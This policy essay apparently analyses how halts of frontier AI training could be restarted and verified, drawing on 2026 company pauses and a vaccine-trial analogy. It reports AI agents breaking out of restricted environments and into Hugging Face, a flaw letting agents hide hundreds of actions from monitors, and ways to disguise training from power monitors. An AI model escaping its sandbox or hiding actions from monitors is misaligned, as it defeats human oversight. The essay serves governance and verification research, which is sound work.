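Anthropic's April freeze had the clearest restart rule of the five, although it stopped changes to the environments rather than all training. Staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and put those back only after repairing them. The company also set strict exit criteria for teams it had moved to security work. But Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use.

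The summer incidents also exposed a weakness in the evidence. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as its models had shown. It has since added tests for that behaviour. A company that restarts because its model has passed such checks may be relying on a test that cannot detect the problem, much as a small vaccine trial with no cases of a rare illness provides little evidence about the risk of that illness.

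OpenAI's September pause ended after 11 days. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found several previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, some of which gave them access to the live internet. OpenAI fixed these. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility of a more difficult route.

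When training resumed, OpenAI's models could use only stored copies of web pages. This condition was more substantial than the extra warnings and monitoring in the vaccine trials, and closer to the design changes regulators required for the 737 MAX.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. There is no sign that OpenAI needed their agreement to resume.

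OpenAI apparently did not need the government's permission to delay its Astra model in August. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A company can also change its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer, so a company may still pause after weakening its pledge, but outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to the old promise.

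### What public authorities can order

The European Union has the strongest relevant powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

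Those powers mainly concern models on the European market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. However, providers of the most capable models must also address risks that arise during development, so the Commission could arguably require a company to change how it trains a model it already sells in Europe. The Commission probably could not stop an American company from training an entirely new model in the United States. The Act also has no procedure for approving a restart.

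The United States has no federal equivalent of a clinical hold for AI training. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on developers. According to Lawfare, some provisions apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. California requires large developers to publish a safety plan. Developers there must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, generally requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law gives officials a procedure for halting a training run or approving its restart.

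California's 15-day reporting deadline leaves the same gap as the drug-safety rules did in 2020, because a pause as short as OpenAI's in September could end before the report was due. Some incidents would not have to be reported at all, because the law defines a critical incident narrowly, largely in terms of death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on companies to police themselves. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed it. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might advise a company to stop training, but the accord is voluntary and the company would still decide.

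On 25 September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Reuters. Either country could use the channel to warn the other about a dangerous model, but as announced, it gives neither a say in whether the other trains one.

A government might still try to stop a training run with emergency powers or a court order. It would then have to create rules for restarting the run while the company waited and perhaps sued. Anthropic has argued that governments should have authority to intervene when AI systems present significant risks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, but that argument is about deploying models rather than training them.

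### What the proposals say about restarting

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out an early plan in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too.

The idea of slowing or pausing AI development gained support inside AI companies in 2026. In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). In July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress across the industry.

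AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains a more formal plan based on a maximum level of risk. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an entire treaty.

| Proposal | Who decides on a restart | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | The developers, with an auditor or legal duties in some versions | Resume once safety thresholds are met | Analysis of the dangerous ability and of new precautions |
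| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei | Companies, with outside evaluators checking | Take enough time to make models safe; no halt proposed | Evaluators' direct access to models and training |
| AI Futures Project | Not stated for a restart; government would set the limit | Stay below a maximum risk | Estimates by outside assessors |
| Scher and colleagues, one paused run | An international technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | The body considers the run safe | Monitoring and saved copies of the model |
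| Scher and colleagues, the whole halt | The United States and China | Both must agree | Suggested conditions, still open to debate |

Alaga and Schuett included a restart condition in their plan from the beginning, but its strength depends on who applies it. They describe four versions of the plan, in which developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, submit to a common auditor or follow a legal requirement. A developer that judges its own compliance could resume as freely as OpenAI did in August. They also warn that competitors who agree to pause together might break antitrust law.

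The employees' letter has no restart clause because its 1,224 signatories wanted the option of a later pause and were not asking for a halt. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, according to the text that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

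Amodei does not propose a halt either. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, summarises his plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would eventually seek a wider agreement. The evaluators would check that a company had taken adequate time over safety and could report one that had not, but the summary mentions no power to keep a training run stopped.

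Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains "pacing" similarly. She said on X that it meant enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is sensible, since a fixed delay cannot show that a model is safe. But someone must set the standard and decide whether the company has met it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei discussed principles for legislation and noted that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

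The AI Futures Project's preferred limit could serve as a restart rule if assessors applied it to a halted run. In the project's example, a company may create less than a 1 per cent risk per month of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. A company that stayed just below that limit every month would create a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. Assessors also have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. The project warns that the scheme would need long preparation and might be hard to carry out competently.

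Scher and colleagues make the most detailed proposal, a treaty that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the number of basic calculations a run uses). Several existing models exceed that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If monitoring revealed worrying behaviour, a technical body could pause the run "until it deems it safe".

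Both countries would have to agree to lift the whole halt. The draft suggests waiting for a field of alignment research with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods would work on far more capable systems, and strong controls against misuse. Any new development might then happen in a single project under global monitoring. These conditions are much vaguer than the limits on training, and the draft leaves their details for later debate. Under the assumptions used earlier for five regulators, two countries with a veto each would still block 36 per cent of safe restarts.

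The vetoes could also weaken the halt. Either of the two countries can veto any decision of the technical body, apparently including an order to pause a training run on its own territory. If the body's director tightens a limit in an emergency, the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it, though the main ban continues even if they disagree.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with less computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in about four years, and its developer could train it without approval.

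### The case against halting

The most common objection is that a country or company that stops will lose to one that does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain from cooperating but each is tempted not to. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they conclude that a halt must be global. Someone who thinks a global agreement is impossible could use the same estimate to argue against stopping at all.

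The first political reactions supported the pessimists. President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given the newspaper some grounds for this, since he also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. The pauses of 2026 did not really test these objections, because eleven days is a small part of a six-month lead and a company can withstand a short stop much more easily than an open-ended one.

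Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during an internal test.

A long halt would also delay whatever good the next models could do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. His forecast may be far too optimistic, but if it is right, much of the harm from a long halt would fall on patients. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models and so keep today's benefits, but cures that depend on new models would still be delayed.

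Scher and colleagues accept that drawback because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Most respondents put it lower, and a halt lasting decades is much harder to justify for someone who thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller.

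Stopping can also interfere with safety research, as when OpenAI's pauses interrupted some evaluations and alignment work. Some researchers hope that more capable models will help solve the alignment problem, in which case a long halt would be self-defeating. Scher and colleagues reply that a model capable enough to help might already be too dangerous to trust. Amodei, who wants slower progress rather than a halt, describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which suggests that researchers would still have plenty to study during a halt.

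Other critics would rather build defences, as societies do against most dangerous technologies. Better AI could, for example, find and repair software flaws before criminals exploit them. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps those with biological weapons, may remain much easier to carry out than to stop, and that defences that would eventually work may come too late.

Enforcing the draft treaty could be oppressive, because governments would locate AI chips, inspect data centres and interview researchers to check that they were not doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues argue that an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. That danger depends on how soon such a technology arrives, but the surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect.

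Some people distrust the companies' motives. Alberto mentions the suspicion that Amodei's essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's highest safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also objects that the company is still racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) while asking the industry to slow down.

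## How separate national restarts of AI training would play out

No group of countries has yet agreed to halt AI training, so any forecast of separate restarts relies on analogy. The 2020 vaccine trials are an imperfect one, because the regulators all wanted a vaccine that worked, while the countries that train the most capable AI models are rivals. A mistaken restart of a vaccine trial would also have hurt mostly local volunteers, whereas a dangerous model could do damage far from where a company trained it.

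### Where the analogy fails

The vaccine was essentially the same in every country, so evidence about one British volunteer mattered in São Paulo too. AI companies, however, train different models using methods they keep secret. If investigators traced an incident to a fault in one company's training tasks, fixing it might make that company's runs safe, but it would reveal little about whether a competitor abroad had the same fault.

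AstraZeneca could not have flown hundreds of American trial participants to Britain for their second doses, but a developer can move a training run by sending the model's weights and code to a data centre in another country. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He adds that a state might never be able to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so other countries could not undo a mistaken restart once the finished model had spread.

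The harm can also cross borders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running on OpenAI's own research computers. But some halts involve no such danger. Anthropic's freeze in April 2026 was about checking training tasks properly. If several countries had ordered a freeze like that, they could have lifted it separately without much risk to one another.

AI investigators would have an easier job than the neurologists of 2020 in two respects. Agencies in five countries could each run a copy of the same model and try to reproduce what it did, whereas only doctors in Britain could examine the sick volunteer. The agencies could also repeat a test thousands of times in a sealed system, while nobody could learn more about a very rare vaccine injury without vaccinating more people. But a country that shared a copy with a rival would be giving that rival the model.

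### A restart on days 6, 26 and 47

Suppose countries A, B and C all stop large training runs on the same day after a serious incident, and each then decides for itself when to resume. If they follow the timing of the 2020 AstraZeneca trial restarts, A resumes on day 6, as Britain did, B on day 26, like Japan, and C on day 47, like the United States. By the time C resumes, A has been training for 41 days.

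One way to estimate A's gain is by the length of task that AI models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) includes an estimate, based on METR's software tests, that the length of task the best models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled about every four months since late 2024. Forty-one days is about a third of that period, so the length would grow by a factor of 2^(41/122), or about 1.26. If C's best model could handle one-hour tasks, A's could handle tasks of about 76 minutes.

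| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | A's gain over B (20 days) | A's gain over C (41 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | METR's software tasks | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| 4.7 months | AISI's cyber tasks, February 2026 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 8 months | AISI's cyber tasks, November 2025 | 1.06 | 1.12 |

These figures are rough. AISI had only six cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and two newer models beat both of its trends by a wide margin. AISI warns that the fitted curve is not a prediction. The curve also tracks the best models from any company at a time when nobody had halted training, so it does not measure what one country would gain by working alone for 41 days.

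Progress also comes in jumps, when a company finishes a model. A would have nothing new by day 47 if its largest run had three months left when it resumed, but it might have a much better model if the run had two weeks left. A model that can work for 26 per cent longer is also not necessarily 26 per cent more dangerous or more useful to an army.

If A and C progress at the same speed after day 47, A stays 41 days ahead. Its lead would grow if A used its better models to speed up its own research.

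Forty-one days is short compared with the existing gaps between countries in AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country that stops while a rival six months behind continues. The rival takes about 12 months to catch up, because it makes much of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. Forty-one days is about 11 per cent of that time, or 31 per cent of the 4.4 months the rival would need if it had as much computing power as the leader. Gan's scenario is invented, but it suggests that a country with a clear lead could wait 41 days and still be ahead.

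On day 6, however, C does not know that its review will end on day 47. The review might take two weeks or a year. The FDA faced the same uncertainty in September 2020, but waiting risked only a delayed vaccine, whereas C would risk losing ground to a rival.

### How the other countries might respond

C's companies would have an immediate reason to train in A. In 2020, according to FDAnews, AstraZeneca said it would "be guided" by health authorities on when each trial could resume. It had little choice about its American trial, because the volunteers were in the United States. An AI company from C, by contrast, could rent chips in A on day 6 and continue its most valuable run there. It would have to use existing data centres, because the fastest frontier data centre construction that Finke cites took about four months. C could ban its companies from training abroad, but would find it harder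 to stop their researchers from taking jobs in A.

The companies that stayed would pressure C's government. By late September 2020, the US government already had to explain the American delay. Whooley (2020), in *AstraZeneca Phase III COVID-19 vaccine remains on hold in U.S*, reported that the health secretary, Alex Azar, had told CNBC that investigators wanted "answers to important questions" about safety. C's ministers would have to give much the same answer to companies losing customers and to generals worried about A's next model.

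B's restart might do more damage to the halt than A's. Until B restarted on day 26, C could dismiss A as reckless, but after that C would be the only country still waiting. Suppose C gave in the next day. If the FDA had done the same in 2020, it would have had about two days to study the older Oxford vaccine data, which it did not expect until about day 25.

C could learn something by waiting, as the FDA did when volunteers in other countries received their second doses. But A might keep its results secret for commercial or military reasons. Six weeks without an incident in A would also be weak evidence of safety, particularly if the danger was a model that behaves well until it is much more capable. C could still copy some of A's advances once it restarted, so it would lose less by waiting.

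C might instead retaliate by refusing to sell A chips, or by restarting early itself. Gan's example shows why a halt can collapse even though every country prefers it to a race. Each of two countries gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the halt and 1.0 if both race, but one that waits while the other advances gets only 0.6. Once A has restarted, C therefore does better in the model by racing than by waiting, whether A cheated or sincerely believed that training was safe. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and a government that greatly feared losing control of AI might still prefer to wait.

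I think the halt would last longest if A restarted openly, on a small scale, and published what it found. C would then know how far A had got and could wait without assuming the worst.

### The case for separate decisions

Separate national reviews can catch mistakes that a single world authority might never look for. European regulators restricted a type of landing approach by the 737 MAX that American regulators had allowed, and the FDA asked for data that might have revealed a similar injury from older vaccines.

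A single authority would also have forced every country to restart on its schedule. If the FDA had decided for everyone in 2020, British volunteers would have waited until late October for a restart that the MHRA considered safe on 11 September. If one authority had needed China's consent to return the 737 MAX to service, airlines everywhere might have kept it grounded for another year or more.

An authority that controlled AI training would attract lobbying both for and against lifting a halt. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the terms of any restart condition, whatever its purpose, while others might try to keep a halt in place after it was no longer needed. The authority might also depend on the developers for staff who understood the models, which would make it easier to capture. If there were several agencies, a company would have to persuade each of them.

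These are good arguments for separate reviews but weaker ones for separate restarts. Countries could each examine the evidence and still agree that none would resume training until enough of them were satisfied. A government convinced that training was safe might then have to wait for others. The main doubt about any joint rule is whether the United States or China would accept that.

### Notice, evidence and cause

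An AI agreement would first have to settle who must be told when a company stops training, and how soon. In 2020, key FDA officials reportedly learned of the vaccine trial's pause from the news, two days after it began. A company can report a stop before it knows the cause, so the agreement could require it to notify every member government within 24 hours and to send the suspected cause later. Companies might hesitate to pause if every pause alarmed foreign governments, so they should have to report only stops prompted by a suspected danger to people or computers outside the company.

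Regulators should notify each other of a restart before it happens. Brazil's regulator got no notice from the MHRA in 2020. A week's notice from 11 September would have delayed British injections by about four days, but it would have let the other regulators ask questions while the answers might still have changed the decision.

All the members should then work from one evidence file, in a format agreed before any incident. Oxford's older vaccine data reportedly reached the FDA in the wrong format. For an AI incident, the file might contain the training tasks, the monitoring logs, a saved copy of the model and the results of every test, including failed ones. Everyone should also get the same wording of the findings. In 2020, South African volunteers received a more definite version of the findings than British volunteers did.

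Companies will resist handing such a file to a foreign rival, since it could reveal how to build the model or break into their systems. Inspectors could examine the most sensitive parts at a secure site and give governments only their conclusions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to check claims about a model without exposing its contents, but engineers have not yet built or tested many of the tools. An error in a shared file can mislead every country at once, so each should be able to ask for more evidence, as the FDA did. A deadline for those requests would keep them from continuing indefinitely.

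The company's engineers would have to give the first account of what went wrong, as the doctors at the trial sites did, but they should not make the final judgment. Independent neurologists disagreed with the site doctor about one of the three spinal illnesses, and Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings. The American safety board of 2020, which oversaw several companies' vaccines, is a useful model. A panel with access to incidents at every AI developer could notice a fault that each company had mistaken for an isolated problem.

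The panel must also be free to report that it does not know the cause. Reviewers never explained the September illness, and if the rules had required an explanation, the trials might never have resumed. An agreement could also let a company restart training without an explanation if it demonstrated that the same failure could no longer do harm outside its own systems. OpenAI attempted this with its break-out tests of September 2026, but it judged the results itself.

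### Votes and time limits

A majority vote usually makes fewer mistakes than separate decisions, but it is hard to enforce on a great power that loses the vote. A compromise would require approval from both the United States and China, plus at least one of three other members. If members make independent errors at the invented rates used earlier for the five regulators, this rule would allow 0.3 per cent of unsafe restarts, compared with 1 per cent if only the two powers had to approve. Both rules would block about 36 per cent of safe restarts. The other three members could not resolve a deadlock between the two powers.

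Members should submit their conclusions at the same time, so that none simply follows another the way Italy followed Germany in March 2021. Some voters should be countries that train no frontier models, because they have less to gain from an early restart.

The agreement must also specify what happens if nobody decides. An American clinical hold continues even when the FDA misses its 30-day deadline. The same rule for an AI training halt would be safe, but it would let a member block a restart by doing nothing. If the halt lapses instead, a member that wants to resume only has to delay the vote. Finke notes that companies could also use the time before a known expiry date to prepare for a burst of development.

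Finke examined arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that specified the conditions under which its restrictions would have achieved their purpose, so past treaties offer little help in deciding when to lift a training halt. He recommends a five-year limit on the size of training runs, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

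A halt also becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months during a halt. A rival that secretly resumed training at the start of the halt would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that resumed two years later would need only 5.7 months. The leader would have less time to detect the violation and respond, so both countries would have to spend more on monitoring. In his example, the agreement is no longer worth its cost to them after about 19 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth making at all.

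The risk depends even more on what happens after the halt. Gan calculates a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe after a two-year joint pause if the danger ends once the first country has developed its most advanced AI. If the second country's development is still dangerous after that, the chance is 79 per cent.

For a halt prompted by a single incident, I would let it continue by default but require each member to vote and publish its reasons within 30 days. The halt would lapse after 90 days unless the members renewed it. Setting the deadlines in advance matters more than their exact length, so that nobody has to guess how long a review might take, as the public had to in 2020.

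Members would still need a lawful way to leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on the time a country outside the agreement might need to build a competing data centre. A government that gave notice on the first day of the halt could restart on about day 120, long after all three restarts in the scenario. A notice requirement like this would have prevented the separate restarts of 2020, but it might also keep cautious governments from joining.

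### Restarting in stages and stopping again

Unlike the vaccine trials, AI training can resume in parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes monitoring that would let chips do permitted work while large training runs remained banned. Finke similarly expects the permitted amount of computing to rise gradually, in stages. After an incident, countries could allow small runs first and then larger ones, with a review at each step. But a small run may not reveal a danger that appears only in a more capable model.

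Countries could also let one training run go ahead while inspectors from all of them watched. This test would deliberately provide the kind of evidence that the FDA got from earlier restarts abroad, and sharing the results would remove most of the advantage of going first. The best country to host the run might be one that is some months behind the leader. Its run would mostly produce abilities that the leader's models already had, making it less likely to create an unfamiliar danger. The leader would lose part of its lead and would probably want something in return.

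The restart terms should include the conditions for halting training again. The sponsors and regulators did not announce any such conditions in 2020, although another spinal illness could have ended the vaccine trial. For AI, the conditions might be any unauthorised access to an outside computer, or a repeat of the behaviour that caused the first halt.

Any member should be able to call a short stop, because waiting for a vote could take too long. A member might abuse that power just before a rival finished an important model. To discourage this, the stop could also apply to the caller's own training and expire after two weeks unless a majority votes to extend it. Members should also be able to restore a halt that a quick review has ended, because such a review can miss a real risk. The European Medicines Agency reached a conclusion on blood clots within a week in March 2021, but recognised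 the rare clotting syndrome as a side effect only in April.

### Penalties for an early restart

Britain was not penalized for restarting its trial first in 2020, and should not have been, because other countries could keep their own trials paused. Banning a foreign AI model from its market would protect a country much less, because training would continue abroad and the model might still attack computers in the country that banned it.

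Proposals for AI agreements contain little detail on penalties. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the "escalation ladder", the order in which governments should increase their response to a violation, as a question that still needs research. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements but leave open what should happen after a violation is found. Scher and colleagues are more specific and suggest economic sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the forbidden project.

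The harshest response to one country's early restart is for everyone else to restart too, which would end the halt and harm the countries that had kept to it as well as the one that broke it. The agreement could begin with milder steps, such as an immediate inspection, a demand for the results of the early training run and a suspension of chip sales. It should also treat an open restart more leniently than a secret one. A government that honestly disagrees with the others would then have a reason to say so, as Britain in effect did when it restarted the vaccine trial.

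Even strong penalties may fail against a determined state. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and has not returned, although many of the other parties still do not accept that it left lawfully.

### Checking that the halt still holds

A country that broke an AI training halt would hide it, unlike the Serum Institute, which said openly in 2020 that its Indian trial was continuing. Inspectors would have to check the data centres they knew about and find any others.

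Baker and colleagues describe six independent ways to check on a country's AI training: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. Only the last three, which rely on people, could start with little preparation. STAT learned of the 2020 pause within two days, which suggests that such sources can work quickly. But a government hiding a military project might threaten to jail staff who talked, which AstraZeneca did not do.

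Power meters are a promising way to check known data centres because inspectors can attach them outside the operator's equipment. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from this rhythm. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported a method that detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

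They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective, which varied the amount of work in each step, concealed up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Small-scale tests suggested that an operator hiding a run would also need roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. But these results come from simulated power data, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger the alarm. At 0.1 per cent a day, inspectors watching 1,000 data centres could expect about one false alarm daily, so they would need a slower and more reliable second check, such as reading the logs or visiting the site.

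Measurements on individual chips can be more precise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current drawn by one chip during permitted work, then looked for departures from that pattern. His monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary work, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

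Kimpson also found that an operator could defeat the check by mixing about a minute and a half of training into the 28 minutes of supposedly permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no alarms on permitted work. Inspectors, rather than the operator, should therefore control the chips when the reference recording is made. They should also test the monitor later with several kinds of training, because in Kimpson's experiment a test with ordinary, undisguised training would not have exposed the problem.

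Neither method would detect a training run that had moved abroad. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a way that rival states could both trust. The record might show a company sending a model's weights to another country during the halt. The device is still an outline design.

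Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually find an unconcealed site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size looks much like a hospital or a supermarket from above. Inspectors cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is hiding it.

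Small sites matter more if the limit on training is low, such as the 10²⁴ calculations that Scher and colleagues propose. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a well-run site might get 40 per cent of that from each one.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 16 | 5 years |

A site of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed the limit within the 41 days between the first and last vaccine trial restarts in 2020. This supports Scher and colleagues' proposal to ban groups of more than 16 such chips outside monitored sites. But companies could combine many small groups over the internet, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that software is worse at recognising training spread across several providers.

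Monitoring designed for a long agreement could also be too slow for a short one. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of discovery within a year is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat who was caught would lose so much. With the same monitoring, inspectors would have only about a 4 per cent chance of discovering a violation within 41 days.

For a short halt, it may be simpler to switch off the largest training clusters and let foreign inspectors confirm they are off. Barnett considers this a last resort, because chips without power cannot serve customers either. But a government could limit the shutdown to clusters already reserved for training, and for a few weeks the lost income might do less harm than a dispute over whether a rival had secretly restarted.
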